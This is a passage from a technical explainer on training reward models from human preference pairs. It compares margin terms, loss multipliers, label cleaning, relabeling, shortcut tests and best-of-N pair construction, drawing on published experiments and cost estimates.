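| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large terms raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and 0.4 points on average, but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs. The small terms gave most of the gain without that drop. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 batches, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Meta tested all three versions on the same pairs, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable, but the drop on the closest pairs is too small to mean much.

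The margin term also split the reward model's scores into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins split them more sharply. Touvron and colleagues were concerned because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to how scores are distributed. Wider gaps between scores have the same effect as a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. And if most good answers fall in the high cluster, the policy may get little signal about which of them is best. Meta did not report comparing policies trained with and without the term, so we don't know how much harm the split did.

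A year later, Meta removed the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". That explanation is plausible, because a larger dataset gives the model more comparisons from which to learn how far apart two kinds of answer are.

Meta still favored clear pairs when it trained the Llama 3 reward model, using only pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarding those with more similar answers. This is equivalent to multiplying the loss by 1 for the two stronger ratings and by 0 for the two weaker ones. With only two ratings left, a margin term would also have given the model less information about which pairs were clearer.

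Annotators edited some of the chosen answers to improve them, which gave Meta three ranked answers: edited, chosen, rejected. The edited and rejected answers probably differ more in quality than the original pair, so the editing should also have added clear pairs.

### Cleaning the strength ratings

The best comparison of these losses comes from Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which three to five annotators compared each pair of answers. They could choose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3) with no option for a tie, or mark neither answer as valid. The guidelines reserved "much better" for large differences, such as between a correct answer and an incorrect one, and "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste.

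For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three ratings were more than 2 points apart. For example, a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs.

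Agreement between annotators, measured with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, was 0.489 on the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and high-disagreement pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. The measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Much of the rise was inevitable because the researchers selected similar ratings, so it doesn't mean that a new annotator would agree with the labels that closely.

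The cleaning also removed every near-tie on which the three ratings favored different answers. Because the scale has no zero, opposing ratings can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and +1, and any mixture of those averages to roughly zero. The ratings for each remaining pair therefore all favor the same answer. Even the "slightly better" pairs are fairly reliable, so the comparison below does not show how the losses behave on data with many near-ties.

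### Comparing the losses on the same pairs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with three versions of the loss, which were the plain loss, one with a margin term and one with a multiplier. The margin and multiplier were each 1, 2 or 3, depending on the pair's rating. "Slightly better" pairs made up about 43% of the data but received 20% to 27% of the total weight under the multiplier. The researchers also repeated the experiment starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

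| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin term | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Multiplier | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness model | Margin term | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
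| Helpfulness model | Multiplier | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The multiplier gave the best overall score from both starting points, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. Its largest gains over the plain loss were on Chat-Hard and Safety. In many of the "much better" pairs, the worse answer is good apart from a wrong fact or a broken instruction. Learning to distinguish these pairs well should help a model notice similar flaws elsewhere, including in Chat-Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle.

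Some of the gain may be luck, because each overall RewardBench score is the best of up to 12. The researchers tried three learning rates and tested up to four saved versions of the model for each. A single score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point. Luck is less likely to explain the whole gain, because the multiplier led from both starting points.

Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as changing the loss. When the researchers put the high-disagreement pairs back, the score of the best model in the table fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the ratings instead of the closest three, the score fell to 92.3. They did not test putting back the near-ties.

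To explain the multiplier's success, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare the sizes of the losses on pairs rated "much better". The table also shows the push, which is what changes the model.

| Current margin | Loss with margin term of 3 | Push | Loss with multiplier of 3 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
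| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

They worry that the high loss of 2.13 on a correctly ranked pair could move the model away from its correct prediction, but both losses push that pair's margin up by nearly the same amount. The losses differ more at the extremes, where the multiplier pushes almost three times as hard on a serious mistake and less than a third as hard on a pair the model has already learned. Pushing further on learned pairs can make the others harder to fit, because all pairs share the same network weights.

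The multiplier does not guarantee moderate scores. The team's final model, trained with it, scored RewardBench answers between −33.5 and 2.7, though a last step that exaggerated the changes made in training probably widened that range. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning with the reward models trained on the plain loss or the margin term, so their results do not show whether the choice of reward-model loss affects the resulting policy. The three losses produced about equally good policies when used in DPO.

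### What else a multiplier amplifies

A multiplier strengthens the effect of wrong labels as well as correct ones. An inverted pair with a margin of −4 has a push of 0.98 under the plain loss and 2.95 with a multiplier of 3. With a margin term, the push from one pair cannot exceed 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues expect the multiplier to be more robust to annotation errors, because most errors occur on slight preferences. That assumption is reasonable for their cleaned data but riskier when each rating comes from one annotator, since annotators sometimes strongly prefer opposite answers.

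Giving clear pairs more weight can also make the reward model rely more on a surface feature. In the earlier example with quality and length, the reward model ranked a test pair correctly, with a margin of 0.24, when only 5% of the training pairs were opposed, meaning the better answer was shorter. Suppose raters slightly prefer long answers, so they call the better answer "slightly better" in the opposed pairs and "much better" in the rest. If those labels get multipliers of 1 and 3, the margin on the test pair falls to −0.04, and the worse answer gets the higher score.

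Larger multipliers increase both risks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that is multiplied by 10 for a good-versus-bad pair, by 3 for a pair one grade apart, and by 1 for a pair with equal grades. The paper calls this a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin", although the multiplier is outside the logarithm and a margin normally goes inside it. Developers comparing results from different papers should check the formula as well as the name.

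*AdaJudge* (2026) uses a gentler version. Its multiplier grows with the square root of the preference strength, so ratings of 1, 2 and 3 would give multipliers of 1, 1.4 and 1.7. It also multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's current probability for the chosen answer and γ is a constant. With γ at 1, this factor cuts the push from 0.50 to 0.42 at a margin of 0, and from 0.12 to 0.03 at a margin of 2. The combination favors pairs with a wide quality gap that the model has not yet learned, like the earlier dosage pair. For the same reason, it also favors clear pairs with inverted labels.

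### Margin terms that change during training

Human strength ratings are expensive and often missing, so some researchers estimate them. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), Qin, Feng and Yang had GPT-4 rate preference strength in HH-RLHF and used the ratings as margin terms. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%, a gain similar to Meta's.

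Qin and colleagues also propose a method that needs no ratings. They use the average margin in each training batch as the margin term for every pair below that average. If three pairs have margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the average is 2, so the first two get a margin term of 2 and the third keeps the plain loss. But every below-average pair has a push of at least 0.5, however wide its margin already is. The average rises as the margins grow, which encourages the score inflation that a finite target would prevent.

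More recent work disagrees about which pairs need a large margin term. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, do the opposite of Llama 2 and give larger terms to pairs that look similar and that the model can barely separate. They calculate a cost for matching a chosen answer with a rejected one:

cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(m))

With γ at 0.5, a clear pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a margin of 4 has a cost of 0.16, while a pair with a similarity of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1 has a cost of 0.71. The margin term for each pair is a weighted sum of these costs over all the rejected answers in the batch, including answers to other prompts. Lower-cost matches get more weight, so an answer's own partner, which usually resembles it most, may get little.

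Li and colleagues report faster training, and better accuracy than several existing methods on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Their rule should help with pairs like the calendar answers, which differ greatly in quality despite nearly identical wording. But it exaggerates the score gap between answers that are nearly tied in quality. If 62% of labels favor one answer, the best-fitting gap is 0.49 under the plain loss and 0.72 with a margin term of 0.7.

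*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model should learn the distance between two answers, because ignoring it can lead to overfitting on noisy data. Afsharrad and colleagues learn this distance without choosing margin terms by hand. They treat each rating as a range of the margin, which is the difference between the two answers' scores, and learn the boundaries between the ranges along with the scores. Suppose training puts "slightly better" between 0 and 1, "better" between 1 and 2.5, and "much better" above 2.5. The chance of each rating is the chance that the margin plus random noise falls in its range. For a pair with a margin of 2, the chances are 15% for "slightly better", 35% for "better", 38% for "much better" and 12% for a preference for the other answer.

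For pairs rated "much better", the strongest rating, this loss is exactly the margin loss, with the learned boundary of 2.5 as its margin term. The other ratings also have an upper limit on the score difference. The loss pulls the difference toward 1.75, the middle of the range, for a "better" pair and toward 0.5 for a "slightly better" pair. If the difference is 2, the loss pushes the scores apart for a "much better" pair and together for the other two.

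This gives developers a clearer reason for treating the ratings differently, but it does not by itself stop scores from growing. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training pair in its correct range, the best solution is unbounded, so they add a penalty. They report that their method matches or beats margin terms, multipliers and soft labels on several benchmarks and predicts the rating to within one level about 85% of the time.

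### Asking which preference is stronger

Labelers may find it easier to compare the strength of two preferences than to rate the strength of one. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show a labeler two preference pairs and ask which pair has the stronger preference. The model's current margin on the weaker pair then becomes the margin term for the stronger one. The method could be used for reward models, but they tested it only with DPO.

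In their main experiment, they worked out the comparisons from UltraFeedback's existing ratings and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy six times with each loss. The table shows the accuracy of the policy's implicit rewards on held-out pairs. They used a separate reward model to determine win rates against a policy trained with ordinary DPO.

| DPO loss | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – |
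| Margin term of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin term equal to the rating difference | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Multiplier equal to the rating difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, sampled at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, every pair used equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |

In these DPO results, the margin term produced a much better policy than the multiplier, although their accuracy was nearly the same. This does not contradict Nvidia's results. In DPO, widening a margin directly changes what the policy writes, so a margin term moves the policy further from its starting point. In a reward model, widening a margin only spreads out the scores.

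The last two rows differ in how much they emphasize clear pairs. In one version, the researchers drew two pairs at random and trained only on the stronger one, so a pair stronger than 90% of the others was used about nine times as often as a pair stronger than only 10%. This version was worse at ranking held-out pairs but produced the better policy. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that using every pair equally often made the model overfit noisy labels on weak preferences, at the expense of the strong ones.

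## How should a dataset designer decide whether to keep or collect clear pairs?

A designer should keep the clear pairs already in a dataset unless a check shows that they do harm, and should pay for more only if they cover something the reward model has not learned. The standard is higher for new pairs because labeling a pair costs far more than training on it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on curating 40 million public preference pairs, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one human-labeled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on that pair costs roughly a hundredth of a cent.

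### What 60,000 clear pairs cost to keep

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 clear pairs, on which the reward model has a margin of 4, and 40,000 close pairs, on which it has a margin of 0.5.

| | Share of computing time | Gradient weight per pair | Total gradient weight | Share of gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 clear pairs | 60% | 0.018 | 1,079 | 7% |
| 40,000 close pairs | 40% | 0.378 | 15,102 | 93% |

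The clear pairs take most of the computing time but contribute about 7% of the gradient. Deleting 50,000 of them would halve the training time. It would also raise the share of close pairs in each batch from 40% to 80%, so each training step would do about twice as much, but there would be half as many steps. The total gradient from the close pairs would stay about the same, so deletion would save time without fixing any problems in the reward model.

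The compute savings are also small at this scale. If each pair has 1,000 tokens, one pass over all 100,000 pairs takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on one data-center GPU. A developer with tens of millions of pairs would save much more.

The table assumes that every label is right. If 2% of the clear labels are inverted, those 1,200 pairs have a margin of −4 and a total weight of 1,178, compared with 1,058 for the other 58,800. Finding the mislabeled pairs would probably improve the model more than deleting the correctly labeled ones.

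### Relabel a blind sample

A designer should first draw 200 clear pairs at random and have people judge them again. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a protocol worth copying. Annotators see the prompt, a reference answer and two anonymous answers, but not the model names or automatic scores. They can pick either answer, call a tie, or mark the pair as impossible to judge, and they put correctness before length, fluency and formatting. A designer should also hide the original label and shuffle the order of the answers. If the annotators call many ties, the pairs are less clear than they looked.

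Suppose the annotators reverse 4 of the 200 labels. The estimated error rate is then 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5%, or between 470 and 3,000 inverted labels among 60,000 pairs. By the earlier formula, the margin on such pairs would settle at 4.8 with the lower error rate and 2.9 with the higher one. A sample of 200 can therefore rule out a badly labeled dataset, but it can't measure a small error rate precisely. With 20 reversals in 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to between 1.3% and 3.1%.

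Relabeling a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but finds few of the errors. To find more, the designer can also relabel the pairs with the highest loss, leaving those results out of the error-rate estimate.

Public reward models can help with the search. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in several DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. The other 20% to 30% aren't necessarily wrong, because the model also makes mistakes and some pairs are near-ties.

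Liu and colleagues measured how far such disagreements can be trusted. They used different reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip, then asked people to judge a sample of each.

| Reward model used | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 61% |
| A model trained on the team's human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
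| The same model combined with the team's best other model | 86% | 92% |

Flipping labels based on an ordinary public model's predictions is only slightly better than chance. A designer without a large set of verified labels should use such a model to choose which pairs to recheck, and have people decide whether to change the labels.

### Predict the labels without reading the answers

Next, the designer should test how well surface features alone predict the labels. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style over Substance* for 1,625 pairs of written descriptions of people's emotions in video clips. They trained a logistic regression on 18 features, which recorded only the lengths of the descriptions and which systems wrote them. It scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, compared with 66.8 for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with access to the text, video and audio.

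Every pair compared two different systems, and the systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A simple word-frequency classifier could identify which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. When people preferred the description from the system that usually lost, the trained models scored between 20 and 42, well below chance. Surface features still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length, so matching lengths did not solve the problem.

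A designer should test length, format and source both separately and together. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) suggests other features to test, including variety of vocabulary, sentiment and agreement with the user. Length alone does not always separate chosen answers from rejected ones. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

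The number of pairs that oppose a shortcut matters more than the test's accuracy. If the longer answer wins in 90% of the 60,000 clear pairs, 6,000 pairs still oppose the length shortcut. In the earlier example with two features, about 2% opposing pairs was enough for the model to rank a test pair correctly. If the source predicts 99% of the labels, only 600 opposing pairs remain, and many of those could be labeling errors. The designer should relabel them first, because a pair with an inverted label looks just like a correctly labeled pair that opposes the shortcut.

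Another useful test is to train a reward model on only the beginning of each answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the first half or less of each answer do about as well as those trained on whole answers. A similar result on clear pairs is a reason to look for openings that give away which answer is better, like the "No" and "Yes" in the singer's-address pair, though it may only mean that good answers start well.

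When a shortcut is this strong, changing the training method may not help. Yang and colleagues trained a model with separate scores for length, source and content, then kept only the content score, which did no better than chance. However, the procedure may have removed some real quality along with the style. They recommend fixing the data by matching lengths and balancing how often each system wins within each pairing.

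### Find what only the clear pairs cover

A pair can be necessary even if its gradient weight is small. If the designer deletes every pair about private addresses and retrains, the new model will have no examples showing that disclosing one is wrong.

The designer should therefore tag each pair with its topic and the flaw that makes the rejected answer worse, then count clear and close pairs in each group. Language models can do most of the tagging. When Liu and colleagues checked 500 automatic tags by hand, 96.2% of the topic categories were correct. Coverage can be uneven. Information-seeking and coding prompts made up 73% of their data, while role-playing made up 0.37%.

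The counts might look like this invented example:

| Topic and flaw | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, program does not run | 22,000 | 9,000 | Thin out if computing time matters |
| Privacy, answer reveals an address | 700 | 0 | Keep all |
| Medicine, wrong dose | 40 | 15 | Collect more |

A designer who thins the clear pairs should remove near-duplicates first, so that the remaining pairs still vary in their prompts, sources and flaws. In DPO experiments, Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best of five public datasets and gave better results on key benchmarks. They selected pairs by topic, prompt quality and a reward model's scores, and found that filtering on prompt quality or reward alone was not enough.

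### Train with all, half and none of them

These checks can show that clear pairs look harmless or redundant, but only training can show what they do. The designer needs five mixtures:

| Mixture | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clear pairs, rest fixed | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Half the clear pairs, rest fixed | 30,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| No clear pairs | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
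| Original proportions, smaller dataset | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Half the original share of clear pairs, smaller dataset | 12,000 | 28,000 | 40,000 |

The top three rows show the effect of deleting clear pairs and changing nothing else. The bottom three have the same total number of pairs, so a designer deciding which kind to collect can use them to compare the value of each kind per example.

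The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the reward model's accuracy is 75% with all 100,000 pairs, 74% with the 40,000 close pairs alone, and 72% with 40,000 pairs in the original proportions. Close pairs are more useful per example, but deleting the clear ones still lowers accuracy by a percentage point. A designer who compared only the equal-sized mixtures might have thrown away useful data.

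Each mixture should get at least three runs with different random seeds, one pass over the data, and a learning rate suited to its size. At the rate above, all 15 runs would take about 30 GPU-hours. Small differences in score are weak evidence that one mixture is better, because when Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three deliberately similar subsets, the models' average scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

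The test pairs need more care than the training pairs. The designer should set them aside before training, get several human labels for each, and report accuracy by the size of the quality gap, since an average can hide poor ranking of good answers. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds a test set of this kind for AI agents. It separates pairs whose median scores differ by one point from those that differ by two or more, and keeps only pairs whose label a second judging pass confirms.

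The developer should also check that the reward model does the job it is being trained for. For best-of-N selection, people can compare the answers that each reward model picks from the developer's own policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, test accuracy was a better guide to best-of-N results when the test set had more answers per prompt, though the benefit shrank quickly and did not clearly extend to PPO. For reinforcement learning, a short training run is a better test, provided the developer first rescales the reward models' scores to the same spread.

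### What each result implies

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Many labels are inverted | Relabel before changing anything else |
| Labels are right, and removing the pairs makes the model worse or narrows its coverage | Keep them |
| Half the pairs give the same results in every group | Thin them out if computing time matters |
| Labels are right, but a surface feature predicts nearly all of them | Rebuild the rejected answers |
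| The model detects bad answers but picks poorly among good ones | Spend on close pairs |

The designer rebuilds a rejected answer by keeping the flaw and removing everything else that gives it away. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains reward models that write out their judgments, uses the public dataset Code-Preference-Pairs. The dataset's makers put bugs into working programs, then removed comments that mentioned the errors. The correct and broken programs look alike, so a reward model has to find the bug.

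Changing the rejected answer may matter more than changing the chosen one. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that learns which statements express the same opinion. When the matching and non-matching statements were both easy, accuracy on hard cases was 71.1%. It rose to 74.1% when only the matching statements were hard, 78.9% when only the non-matching ones were, and 79.9% when both were. That model is not a reward model, but a designer could run the same comparison on preference pairs.

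Rebuilt pairs should supplement a varied dataset, not replace it. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only on Code-Preference-Pairs, and it averaged 61.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for a model trained on the best single public dataset.

### How many raters does a close pair need?

If several people rate each pair, the designer can tell a near-tie from a mislabeled pair. The designer can also use the share of votes as the training target, which would be 0.6 if five people split three to two.

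Extra votes are much less helpful for identifying the better of two similar answers. At a true gap of 0.5, one rater picks the better answer 62% of the time, a majority of three 68%, and a majority of five 72%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, five votes on one pair carry no more information than single votes on five pairs with similar gaps, and five pairs cover more prompts. For training data, it is therefore often better to buy more pairs than more votes. Having several raters is more useful for test pairs, disputed labels and high-stakes topics.

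Two papers show how to test this with a fixed number of labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 labeled three times. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains models to predict how raters will split, uses either 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or 50,000 with one. It argues that single labels can still recover the true split on average, but repeated labels give a less noisy target.

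A designer can try this on public data before paying for labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having four labels for each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. The designer could train one reward model on a single label for every pair and another on all four labels for a quarter of the pairs. They could then check whether the result holds on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses.

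### Choosing N when building best-of-N pairs

A designer who needs new pairs can control how clear they are. In best-of-N construction, for example, the designer pairs the best of N answers to a prompt with either the worst answer or a random one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

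Their simplest case draws the rejected answer independently of the N candidates. Let F be the share of the model's possible answers that are no better than a given answer. If no single answer is very common, the best-fitting margin between answers A and B is about

margin = (N − 1) × ln(F_A / F_B)

An answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.7 higher than one at the 45th when N is 2, 2.1 higher when N is 4, and 10.4 higher when N is 16. The answers haven't changed, so the wider margin reflects how the developer built the pairs, not how strongly people prefer one answer. The model still learns the right order, but its scores spread out more as N grows.

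Larger margins make the order easier to learn from a few pairs, but they come with lower *connectivity*, as Pukdee and colleagues call it. As N grows, almost every comparison includes one of the very best answers, and in best-against-worst pairs the other answer is one of the very worst. Few comparisons are then between middling answers, so two reward models could fit the data equally well and still rank those answers differently.

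In a synthetic experiment, a larger N worked better with few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, an N of 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it beat an N of 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, a larger N again worked better with few pairs, but a small N only matched it as the number of pairs grew and never beat it. For example, 2,048 pairs with an N of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with an N of 2.

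Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should generate more answers per prompt (a larger N) when labels are scarce, and fewer when generating answers is the main expense. But the advice about scarce labels depends on how people find the best answer. The paper counts about log₂N comparisons for a knockout tournament, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Finding the best of 16 answers for 2,048 prompts therefore takes 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as judging 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best answer quickly, as they might with images, or if an AI judge makes most of the comparisons.

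The designer can also change which answers the model writes. The margin between two answers grows faster with N when more of the model's answers fall between them in quality. For safety, this favors adding mediocre answers, between harmful and acceptable ones. In experiments with N = 4, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy on safety pairs, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. Adding high-scoring answers also hurt performance on math problems, because the model's answers were already better than most of the wrong solutions in the test. A designer should therefore check where the important comparisons fall in the quality range before adding bad or excellent answers.

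Melikidze and colleagues' DeltaUCB rule selects pairs with wide predicted gaps, so a judge assesses only two answers per prompt, compared with all 30 for best-against-worst selection. Selection reduces the training data needed for reward models less than it does for DPO. DPO policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, while reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection. The method still has to generate all 30 answers, so it makes sense mainly when labeling costs more than generation.

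### Letting a small target set weight the pairs

A developer can learn how much weight to give each pair instead of deciding by gap size. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of trusted preference pairs from the target domain. They train a reward model on the large dataset with equal weights and measure its loss on the trusted set. They then work backward through the training steps to calculate how a slight change in each pair's weight would have changed that loss. They give more weight to pairs that lowered the loss and less to those that raised it, then repeat the process.

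A half-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 155,000 unweighted human preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site had a loss of 0.663 on separate science, math and coding pairs. Assigning even odds to every pair would give 0.693, so the model had learned very little that transferred. Applying learned weights to the training pairs cut the loss to 0.557. In a comparison with methods that keep or delete whole examples, weighting reached 0.578 and the best deletion method 0.619. When only a small share of the pairs was kept, those pairs tended to have long answers, and Driss and colleagues suspect that the resulting models used length as a shortcut.

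The method also made cheap AI-generated labels more useful. Adding 110,000 pairs labeled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human-labeled pairs did not improve on the human labels alone when all pairs counted equally, but the mixture gave the best result with learned weights. In most tests, the weights also reversed the harm from preferences that the site had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

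Learning the weights took at least four complete training runs to become worthwhile compared with simpler methods. A developer can learn them with a small model, though, because the same weights improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A second version of the method predicts a pair's weight from its text, so it also works on new pairs. The trusted set can be small too. Using 250 of the available science pairs to guide the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

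For the 100,000-pair dataset, the designer could average the learned weights by gap size and topic, then thin out clear pairs with weights near zero and collect more pairs like those in the highly weighted groups. But the weights are only as reliable as the trusted set. If longer answers nearly always win there too, the method will favor pairs that teach a preference for length. The loss can also fall because margins are better sized, even when the rankings stay the same, so the designer should still test accuracy by gap size.

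### What human labels bought in Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest published example of these choices is the two-stage curation by Liu and colleagues. In the first stage, people verified some pairs, and a reward model was trained on the data curated so far. For each verified pair, a retrieval rule fetched similar unverified pairs. It fetched eight if the model had ranked the verified pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right answer, with four at a margin of 0.5 and one at a margin of 4. Language models labeled the new pairs, given similar human-labeled examples.

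The second stage used no further human labeling. The team kept a pair if its label matched a reward model trained on human-verified data and either the language-model judges or the team's best reward model. This produced 26 million pairs. For one experimental model, the team also added the discarded pairs back with their labels flipped.

The table shows what each part contributed in an earlier version of the dataset. It gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds of the first stage, from a starting average of about 70.

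| Treatment of the new pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus flipped labels | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more pairs of unknown quality therefore seems to waste computing time without doing much harm.

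The labeling method also mattered. In a smaller comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needs increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines, code execution and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. Such tools can show which answer is better in a pair that looks close, as a calendar does for the pair about dates. The team prioritized objective questions and discarded pairs on which annotators could not decide, so its results are not evidence for collecting near-ties.

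Liu and colleagues also give an example budget of $50,000, assuming $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per human-guided AI label and $0.01 per automatic consistency check. They allot half to 50,000 human labels and the rest to 500,000 AI labels plus several million checks, but the AI labels alone would use up the second half. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 200,000 AI labels and 1.5 million checks.

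At the same prices, a designer with $10,000 and the 100,000-pair dataset could run automatic checks on all 60,000 clear pairs for $600 and have people relabel 1,000 of them for $500. The remaining $8,900 would pay for one rater on each of 17,800 new pairs, or five raters on each of 3,560.
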